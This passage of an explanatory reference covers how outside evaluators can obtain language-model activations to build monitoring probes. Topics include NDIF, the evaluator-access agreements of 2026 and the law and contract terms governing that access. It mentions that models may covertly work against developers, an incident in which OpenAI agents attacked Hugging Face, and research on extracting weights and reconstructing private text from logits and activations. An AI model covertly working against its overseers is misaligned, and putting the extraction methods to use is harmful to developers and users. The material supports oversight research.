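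The estimate covers a single probe on fairly short transcripts. An agent that works for hours can produce transcripts of 100,000 tokens, and 3,000 of those contain 100 times as much text as the estimate assumes. Generating them at the same speed would take more than 80 hours and cost over $5,000 at $4 per GPU-hour, not including saving the activations.

### Running experiments on NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers read and change the activations of large open-weight models without renting GPUs. Northeastern University developed it, and it runs on Delta, a computer cluster at the University of Illinois funded by the US National Science Foundation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2025) argues that such a service is necessary because most research on models' internals uses models far less capable than the best open-weight ones.

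The user writes an experiment in Python with NNsight, naming the layer to read and marking the values to keep with `.save()`. NNsight turns these instructions into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and where in the model each should happen. NNsight can run the graph on the user's computer or send it to NDIF. The NDIF servers carry out the operations during the model's forward pass and return only the marked values.

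A researcher can therefore debug an experiment on a small local model and then run nearly the same code on a large one. The larger model needs its own layer numbers and a newly trained probe.

NDIF keeps its models loaded and shares them among users. On an ordinary research cluster, each job has to load the model first, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that this setup time grows almost in proportion to the model's size. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits, so even at 5 GB per second, loading it takes nearly three minutes, while the experiment itself may need only a second of computation.

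In a comparison with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers, NDIF generated text at about the same speed. It was much faster when the experiment changed activations, because it needed less communication.

It is best to process the activations on the server and download only the results. For 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens, one layer of Llama 3.1 405B produces 98 GB of activations. Averaging them over each transcript before the download reduces this to 98 MB. If the probe is already trained, the user can include its weights in the experiment and download only 3,000 scores.

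### Who can use it, and for what

As of April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* listed several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of hosted models and offered free registration for an access key. The examples did not include GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5. The selection changes, so a researcher interested in evaluation gaming should check the current list on NDIF's status page before planning a study around NDIF.

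The rules on access are less clear. *Get Started* describes all models as open for public use, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Researchers with neither may want to ask NDIF before relying on these computers. NNsight is available worldwide and works on a user's own hardware.

Neither document specifies limits on waiting times or experiment size, or how long NDIF keeps prompts and results. Since many people share the same models, a large job may have to wait or run in parts. Anyone with confidential transcripts should get written terms first, because the text has to leave their computer. Public datasets and invented conversations are much easier to use.

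eDIF, a smaller European counterpart to NDIF, began as a pilot project at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. It also uses NNsight, so researchers can reuse most of their NDIF code, but they will need to check which models are running and whether the service is accepting new users.

### Buying, renting or sharing

A shared service is the best starting point for a researcher who qualifies for access, wants to study one of the hosted models and has no confidential data. It costs nothing and avoids the work of setting up several GPUs. It is less suitable for a monitor that must run continuously or a study that someone may need to repeat in a year, because the operator can replace the model or change the software.

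Renting GPUs gives the practitioner control over the model, the precision and the software. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that people who run open-weight models themselves don't have to send data back to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw the model they are using. The data still passes through the rental company's machines, so confidential transcripts require a suitable contract here too. For a model as large as Kimi K2.5, renting is usually the only realistic choice for an individual or small team.

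Buying makes sense mainly for smaller models and frequent use. Two RTX 5090s cost $9,400 at August prices and have 64 GB of memory, enough for a 4-bit Llama 70B with about 24 GB left over. The same money would rent one 80 GB GPU for 2,350 hours at $4 per hour, or about 59 weeks at 40 hours a week. This comparison leaves out electricity and the rest of the computer, which add to the cost of buying, and the cards' resale value, which reduces it.

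A university or company that owns a cluster has already paid for the GPUs, but other projects compete for them. It can still save time by trying the experiment on one GPU first and reserving several machines only for the final runs.

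## Obtaining activations from closed frontier models

A researcher who wants a closed model's activations has to get them from the developer, or work with an organisation that already has access.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than before, but mostly to documents, code, staff and unreleased models. Of the seven arrangements in the first table below, only OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire explicitly involves analysing a model's internals.

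### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Two months later, the companies had arrangements with seven evaluator teams.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's other partners are Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that tests AI models for safety risks. A dash in the table means the accounts cited in this section give no details.

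| Evaluator and developer | Announced, length | Place and access | Publication | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 15 October, — | Anthropic's offices; company hardware and internal tools for six people | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | Implied |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | 15 October, — | Place —; review of one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Not mentioned |
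| Accenture at Anthropic | 18 September, — | Inside Anthropic; employee-like access planned, more limited at first | More limited than METR's | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 16 November, four months | Inside OpenAI; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records for six people | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Not mentioned |
| METR at OpenAI | 16 November, — | Embedded; checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | — | Not mentioned |
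| Transluce at OpenAI | 16 November, six weeks | Embedded; selected models, alignment tests and their results | No public results on internal-only models | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | 16 November, — | Inside OpenAI; model internals, including during training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Named, as "model internals" |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, often from partway through training.

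### What METR can see at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", with tools and systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This access probably includes some way to read activations, since Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos Preview relied on them. But the terms don't specify whether METR's staff can run their own hooks or only see results from Anthropic's researchers.

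METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may criticise in public.
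- In the third, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

A researcher with a single question about activations would most likely start in the first tier, which requires Anthropic's approval before publication. But the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its review.

Press reports differ on whether METR's access excludes the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early news agency report, mentions architecture only as something Anthropic can redact from publications. NDTV's later version says the evaluators themselves cannot access it.

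According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's post, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of architecture. Clubic's account, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic withholds architecture by default because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

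The exception matters for activation monitoring because raw activations reveal the model's width and number of layers. The width is the length of each vector, and the number of layers can be worked out from a full set of vectors for one token. Probe scores reveal neither, so Anthropic may find a request for them easier to approve.

### Redaction in practice

Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in certain categories, which Infobae quotes the company as calling narrow and predefined. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

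METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how far AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, rather than only a few narrow categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

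The two descriptions of Anthropic's rights are hard to reconcile, unless different terms applied to this assessment or the categories are broad in practice. Redactions on this scale could remove the layer, the vector size and the training texts from a study of activations, leaving readers unable to judge how the evaluator got the reported AUROC.

Anthropic notes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what information embedded evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work but believes pooled or government funding would be better.

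### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the announcement, in which the company offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

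thezvi, an AI newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at greater length. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI is providing selected models and checkpoints, and the tools and computing power for independent tests. Apollo Research could need activations for this, and earlier in the year it asked developers to provide them by default where they suspect evaluation awareness. The published terms don't specify that it will get them.

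METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. Its access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which ordinarily means having them generate text. An evaluator could do that through a text interface, so METR may have only black-box access, though to models the public can't use. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.

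Transluce is checking the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to assess alignment after training. The first assessment lasts six weeks. The two organisations intend to follow it with about eight more in early 2027, with access to more models and more detail about the tests.

Goodfire's agreement comes closest to activation monitoring. Its interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, will use the company's own software to analyse models, monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Goodfire has shown that it can collect billions of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large model.

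Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. So although Goodfire's agreement gives the most explicit access to model internals, the public may learn less about OpenAI's safety from it than from Apollo Research's two planned reports.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

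OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent assessment of companies' safety controls. It says the access lets assessors run their own evaluations and find failures that OpenAI did not anticipate.

Critics object that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI approves the members of the research teams in many cases and can choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a disinterested critic, but these details come from the published terms.

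Mowshowitz adds that the assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised so much.

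The critics are right about the pledge, because access to "some" of the resources that researchers use, for a fixed task and often a fixed time, is less than an employee has. OpenAI may still be meeting the Accord, which requires less. Mowshowitz himself welcomes the projects as worthwhile work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow.

Access like an employee's also doesn't necessarily include access to activations. Someone with a company laptop and a Slack account can learn a great deal about how a developer makes decisions without ever seeing an activation. Testing a probe doesn't require that kind of access, but it does require activations from a suitable layer. For activation work, the term to look for in these agreements is therefore a right to run code inside the model, or to have staff run it.

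### What earlier evaluators received

Earlier engagements gave evaluators text, documents and conversations with staff. The next table compares their terms.

| Engagement | Date and length | Place and access | Publication | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | 21 July–11 August 2026 | On site; code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary of a longer report, with redactions | Not mentioned |
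| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Summer 2026, six days on site | OpenAI's premises; records of the agents' activity | Public report | Not mentioned |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | February–March 2026 | Place —; non-public information from four companies, including reasoning traces | Public report, with more editorial independence than before | Not mentioned |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Published October 2025 | Place —; internal documents, written answers and interviews | Public review | Not mentioned |
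| Outside tests of OpenAI's o3 | 2025 | Place —; early checkpoints and final candidates for release | OpenAI reported some findings in its system card | Not mentioned |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reasoning traces are the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Developers often hide these traces from customers or replace them with a summary.

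METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, piloted a more intrusive arrangement. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

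Similar conditions would partly suit a study of activations. If the researcher trains the probe on the developer's machines, nobody has to export activations, and only the results need review. But the researcher then depends on the developer's software and can't return to the data later.

Time can limit an investigation more than access does. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated. According to Mother Jones, they were first given two days on site, then invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's. A team studying activations in six days would need working hooks and labelled transcripts before it arrived.

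Longer projects have become more common. In March 2026, METR reported that it had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's agent monitoring. In the October 2025 review, by contrast, the non-public evidence METR received consisted of existing documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can show whether a developer uses activation monitors and how well they performed in its own tests, but the evaluator has to trust the developer's measurements.

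### Government institutes and academic programmes

Government institutes receive models before release, but public accounts mention only access to versions of the model, not to activations. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers. For o3, outside assessors got early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates.

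OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and lets outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these tests covered subjects such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. In such accounts, "access to a checkpoint" may mean use of a private interface that returns only text, without access to the weights.

Experiments with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 show that the UK institute, AISI, has the skills for activation work, but those models have open weights. AISI's software is therefore better evidence of what a government team could do with access to a closed model than of the access developers currently give AISI.

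Academic programmes usually offer less access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run schemes that give selected researchers credits for the companies' ordinary interfaces. The credits pay for more prompts, which helps researchers collect transcripts or build a strong text baseline, but they don't change what the interface returns. Access is still black-box, or grey-box where token probabilities are available.

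An academic without an institutional agreement has two realistic routes to activations, a joint project with the developer's staff or working through an embedded evaluator. In either case, the researcher could supply transcripts, labels and tested code for others to run. Goodfire and Apollo Research are more obvious partners than an evaluator that reviews documents, though their agreements with OpenAI may not allow them to involve anyone else.

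### What the law requires

None of the laws discussed here gives an independent researcher a right to a closed model's activations. The European Commission has the strongest legal power, and the US rules mainly require developers to publish information.

| Instrument | Status in November 2026 | Who could gain access |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The Commission and experts it appoints |
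| EU Code of Practice, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Voluntary; binding on a developer only through its own commitment | Evaluators that the developer appoints |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody; it requires disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | No general right for outside evaluators |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditors or evaluators that companies choose |
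| FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft federal bill | Proposals | Nobody at present |

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

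To carry out an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention activations. If the evaluation needs activations, an interface that returns them or a machine on which the Commission's experts can run hooks would plausibly count as appropriate technical means. A developer might dispute the need for such access, so the Commission would have to show how it serves the purpose of the evaluation.

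The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A university researcher can't invoke Article 92 but could take part as an appointed expert.

Developers can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Appendix 3.4 asks signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, information, time and computing power. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators, whom signatories must normally use for models that pose systemic risks. Exceptions include models similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, and cases where a proper search finds no qualified evaluator.

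What counts as adequate depends on the risk and the evaluation method. Text alone may be inadequate for finding out whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it, so an evaluator who needs to know this can argue for activations. The same argument would fail for an evaluation that only counts completed programming tasks. The developer also chooses its evaluators, so the appendices are more useful to someone already negotiating an evaluation than to someone the developer has turned away.

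California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by accurately reporting that its evaluators had limited access. New York's RAISE Act will add similar transparency duties in 2027. Researchers can still quote a developer's description of its earlier evaluations when asking for comparable access.

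Federal rules could replace some of these state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the proposed FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden a significant part of state law. Neither proposal creates any duty today.

### Describing access by level

The terms "deep", "employee-like" and "adequate" are too vague for a contract. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed more precise terms for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time available for the evaluation, and define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The last column applies these levels to activation monitoring.

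| Level | Access to the model | Information | Use for activation monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Text baselines and replay through a proxy model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Token probabilities, perhaps activations from a few layers |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Free choice of layers, new runs and, if agreed, changes to activations |

Because Charnock and colleagues' grey-box category can include some activations, AL2 alone doesn't settle whether an evaluator could build an activation monitor.

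A single level can also hide an imbalance between access to the model and information about it. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic drew on a good deal of confidential information, but the non-public evidence consisted of documents and answers. Conversely, a visitor with full access to activations but no information about training might build a probe that detects some peculiarity of the training data. It is therefore better to state the level of each aspect separately, such as "white-box access to one checkpoint, substantial information about its training, 20 working days".

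Charnock and colleagues argue that broader access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability and can increase public trust in the result. They acknowledge that it also means more people handle sensitive material, and that the developer needs staff and computing power to support them, but they think technical measures and safeguards from other industries could probably reduce these problems. The EU Code sets out general expectations for access without explaining what they mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the Code's different standards, though they think those standards may change.

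### What to ask for

A request is easier for a developer's security team to assess if it describes a specific experiment and is limited to what that experiment needs, rather than seeking "white-box access" in general. The table shows an example request for a linear probe, using 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. The second column is a modest first stage, and the third is what the researcher could request if the probe beats the text baseline on new kinds of cases.

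| Item | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Residual stream at 25, 50, 75 and 95% of the model's depth | The best depth from the first stage |
| Tokens | The last token before the reply, and the average over the reply | Every token |
| Checkpoints | The released model, at the precision that customers use | One earlier checkpoint and one unreleased model |
| Query budget | 3,000 transcripts, plus 600 for repeats and follow-up tests | A new test set from another source |
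| Compute | One replay of each transcript | Two or three replays, and live runs if necessary |
| Export | Averages and last-token vectors, or only scores | Preferably none; analysis on the developer's machines |
| Publication | Aggregate results, method and limits of access | The same, with a public model as a comparison |

**Layers.** If the request gives each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth, the developer doesn't have to disclose the number of layers. The request should also define the exact point within the layer, for example the residual stream after the MLP's update and before the next normalisation. Otherwise the developer's engineers might save only the update, which has the same shape. A researcher who also wants to change activations should request and justify that permission separately.

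The request should specify which tokens it covers, including whether "the reply" includes hidden reasoning, tool calls and the end-of-turn marker. It should also ask the developer to replay the exact original tokens wherever they are available. The developer can include its hidden system prompt in the replay without showing it to the researcher.

The contract should give each checkpoint a fixed identifier, because the developer may update the model behind a product name or serve it at several precisions. It should also require the developer to keep each checkpoint until after publication. Otherwise, a follow-up test could run on a different model.

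**Query budget.** The number of transcripts should depend on how often the behaviour occurs. If it occurs in 7% of conversations, 3,000 transcripts contain about 210 positive examples. Splitting the transcripts equally between training, validation and testing gives each set about 70 positives and 930 negatives. For validation, 930 negatives are only just enough to set a rough threshold at a 1% false-positive rate.

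The budget also needs a reserve for follow-up tests after the researcher sees the first results. A researcher who must submit every prompt in advance can't investigate a surprising false alarm by changing one sentence and rerunning the prompt.

**Compute.** The calculation itself is often cheap for the developer. Suppose the model uses 500 billion parameters for each token. Replaying the 3,000 transcripts then takes

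3,000 × 1,000 × 2 × 500 billion = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the replay takes about two GPU-hours. Loading a large model onto many GPUs adds time, and real runs are less efficient, but the engineers' time will probably cost more than the replay. Offering hook code that already works in vLLM on an open-weight model can reduce that cost, though the developer may use different serving software.

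The first stage exports eight vectors per transcript. For a model with 16,384 numbers per vector, like Llama 3.1 405B, these total about 790 MB at 16 bits per number, compared with 98 GB for every token at one depth. The request should state where the data will be stored, who may read it and when the researcher will delete it. A developer that refuses to release vectors may still agree to train the probe on its own machines and return the scores.

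Two checks can catch honest mistakes. The researcher can include some transcripts twice under different identifiers and check that the vectors for each pair match, apart from small rounding differences. If the public interface returns log probabilities, the developer can also send those from the replay for the researcher to compare with the public ones. Neither check would stop a developer that deliberately ran a different model.

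The autumn agreements suggest several publication terms to settle before the work starts. The contract should list the grounds for redaction, set a deadline for the developer's review, and let the researcher disclose that redactions exist and whether the conclusions depend on them. METR had the right to disclose this in its November assessment, but the two researchers in OpenAI's summer pilot did not.

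Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A researcher facing a similar clause should get important technical facts in writing, such as the checkpoint and where the hook was attached. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A researcher under such a restriction will still have something to report if the experiment includes at least one public model, even if the unreleased model is more interesting.

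The researcher should also get the right to publish negative results. If a probe with full access does no better than a language model reading the transcript, other evaluators need to know before they spend months negotiating for the same activations.

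## Sharing activations without giving away weights or private data

A developer that shares activations risks revealing parts of the model's design, exposing confidential text, or helping a competitor train a copy. The evidence is strongest for text exposure. Researchers have recovered only small parts of production models' weights, and they did it without activations. Copying a model's behaviour doesn't require activations either.

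### What outsiders can learn about the weights

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on commercial models through interfaces that returned a few log probabilities and let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. If a model turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into 100,000 logits, the logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An attacker who collects slightly more than 4,096 complete sets of logits can work out the model's width, and can recover the unembedding matrix except for an unknown change of coordinates.

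Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover this matrix for two small OpenAI models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048). Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo cost less than $200, and they estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

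Exported activations reveal the model's width. If they came from the final layer and the evaluator also had complete logits for the same tokens, the evaluator could calculate the unembedding matrix exactly, rather than only up to an unknown change of coordinates. This matrix contains only about 1.5% of the parameters in a model like Llama 3.3 70B. A developer can keep it private by exporting activations from a middle layer and withholding complete logits.

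The layers below the last one are much harder to recover from a model's outputs. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network in which 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because the toy's inputs never used them. The share will differ in a real model, which processes far more varied inputs. The argument also assumes that the outsider sees only the model's outputs. Activations from two neighbouring layers show a layer's input and output, which could be enough to train a substitute for it. Exporting activations from one layer, or from a few widely spaced ones, should therefore be safer than exporting them from every layer.

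Sharing gradients is riskier in principle. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which access to gradients was enough to copy a two-layer network almost exactly. But they say such methods don't scale to production language models, which are much larger and contain parts, such as attention, that the methods can't handle. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also ranks recovering parameters or architecture among the most technically difficult attacks. An evaluator who only wants to train a linear probe doesn't need to request gradients.

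### Reconstructing text from activations

A mathematical proof shows that, in GPT-2 and similar models, two different texts never produce the same set of last-layer activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested how easily someone with GPT-2's weights can recover text from its activations. The paper's most accurate setting recovered 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token. An existing method, run for comparison, recovered every text in its test at 0.65 seconds per token.

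An evaluator of a closed model has no weights, so the experiments in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) are more relevant. The paper considers an auditor who receives activations from other people's texts and can also request activations for their own texts. The auditor uses their own texts and the matching activations to train a model that translates activations back into text. About 9,500 general texts were enough to recover much of the content of long prompts to Llama 3.3 70B.

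Logits reveal less about the input. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) could recover only short texts from logits, even with the model's weights. In the table, F1 measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Study and model | What the attacker had | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Słowikowski and Majewski, GPT-2 small | Weights; last-layer activations | Ten tokens from web pages | 97.5% recovered exactly |
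| Dong and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Weights; middle-layer activations | One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | F1 of 86.9 |
| Dong and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | No weights; middle-layer activations, including for about 9,500 texts of their own | Long mental-health prompts | F1 of 90.8; 2% recovered exactly |
| Dong and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | The same | Long coding prompts | F1 of 60.4 |
| Skapars and colleagues, models up to 3 billion parameters | Weights; logits | Up to 17 tokens | Some recovered exactly |

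The coding prompts were harder to recover because they differed more from the attacker's training texts. Recovered text with an F1 of 90.8 can still expose a patient's diagnosis or family problems, even if it doesn't match the original exactly.

The privacy risk of sharing activations depends on who owns the text. If a researcher supplies the transcripts, the only private text their activations can reveal is what the developer added, such as a hidden system prompt or hidden reasoning. The developer can leave out the vectors for those tokens, but the vectors for later tokens may still contain traces of them. Activations from customers' conversations aren't anonymous even if the text is deleted, so the developer should protect them as carefully as the conversations themselves.

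Exporting one averaged vector per transcript reveals less, since the attacks in the table used a separate vector for each token. But Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier studies that reconstructed text from a single vector per passage. Those vectors came from embedding models, which are trained specifically to summarise a text's meaning, so the results may not apply to averaged residual streams.

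Dong and colleagues also tested four defences: rounding the activations, dropping some values, adding noise to the input embeddings, and adding noise calibrated to protect privacy. Each defence either failed to stop the attack that works without weights or badly damaged the model's later computation. A linear probe might tolerate more noise than the model. A developer who wants to export noisy activations should measure both the probe's AUROC and how much text an attacker can still recover.

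### Training a copy

*JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying what a model does from recovering its internal components. One attack it reviews copied ChatGPT's performance on a particular task by training a smaller model on ChatGPT's answers. A competitor can therefore imitate a model using only its text interface.

Activations could make this more efficient because they contain more data per token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. Much of that data is probably redundant, so the ratio greatly overstates the advantage.

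Dong and colleagues trained Llama-3 to match the activations of a medical model derived from it. They then used the trained copy to reconstruct mental-health prompts to the medical model, with an F1 of 43, compared with 32 using the unmodified Llama-3. The training evidently brought the two models' activations closer together. But this is weak evidence that activations would help someone copy a frontier model from scratch, because the copy started from the medical model's own base model and the researchers didn't test whether it answered medical questions any better.

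### How the RUSI task force rates access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a task force on secure access to closed frontier models. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) present an Access–Risk Matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to different security risks. They consulted 39 experts and revised the matrix between three online workshops held from October to December 2025. Task force members and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project, but the paper doesn't necessarily represent its views.

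A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without this type of access. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means its contribution is limited or indirect. The table shows three of the matrix's rows as columns. A dash marks a combination that Hurel and colleagues considered not applicable.

| Risk | Queries and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
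|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding its capabilities | Low | Medium | — |
| Manipulating the model | — | — | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use for serious harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues too long | Medium | — | High |

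The matrix is of limited use for activation monitoring because it groups activations, weights and architecture under "reading internals". Its high rating for theft refers to copying the weights and architecture directly. Nobody can copy the weights from a file of one layer's activations, so the rating is no reason for a developer to refuse to share such a file. The high rating for accidental exposure is easier to justify, but the matrix bases it on leaked designs and weight files and omits the risk that someone could reconstruct private text from activations.

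Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. A future version could rate weights, full activations and probe scores separately.

To guard against theft, they suggest secure enclaves, environments that block exports, session logs and personnel screening. To stop outsiders from rebuilding a model's capabilities, they suggest limiting interfaces to the evaluation task and reviewing query patterns. They also recommend credentials that expire automatically. Developers would be responsible for the technical measures, while responsibility for most procedures and all contract terms would be shared.

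A proposed contract ban on "distillation-style" data logging could interfere with a probe study, because saving thousands of activations to train a classifier might look like collecting data to copy the model. The contract should therefore list which files the evaluator may keep and how they may use them.

### What an evaluator loses by receiving only scores

Suppose an evaluator wants to study 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, using one layer of a model with a width of 8,192. At 16 bits per number, the two possible exports are

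activations: 10,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 164 GB

one score per token: 10,000,000 × 2 bytes = 20 MB

An evaluator who receives only a probe's per-token scores can set a threshold, calculate AUROC, and compare the mean score with the maximum or a rolling mean. They would need the activations themselves to train a different probe, apply a sparse autoencoder, or use an activation oracle to find out what else the activations contain.

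The three-number probe from the beginning of this reference shows how a score loses information about the activation. Its weights are (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and its bias is −0.5. The activations (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and (0, 3.0, 0) both produce 1.0 before the sigmoid, so the evaluator can't use the scores to distinguish them. With a width of 8,192, an activation can change in 8,191 independent directions without affecting the score.

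For example, a lie probe might wrongly flag honest answers to prompts that look like tests. An evaluator who has the activations might find that these answers form a separate group, and could then train a second probe to recognise it. An evaluator who has only the scores can read the flagged transcripts and guess at the cause, but needs another run to check the guess.

Some exports between these extremes would preserve more of this information:

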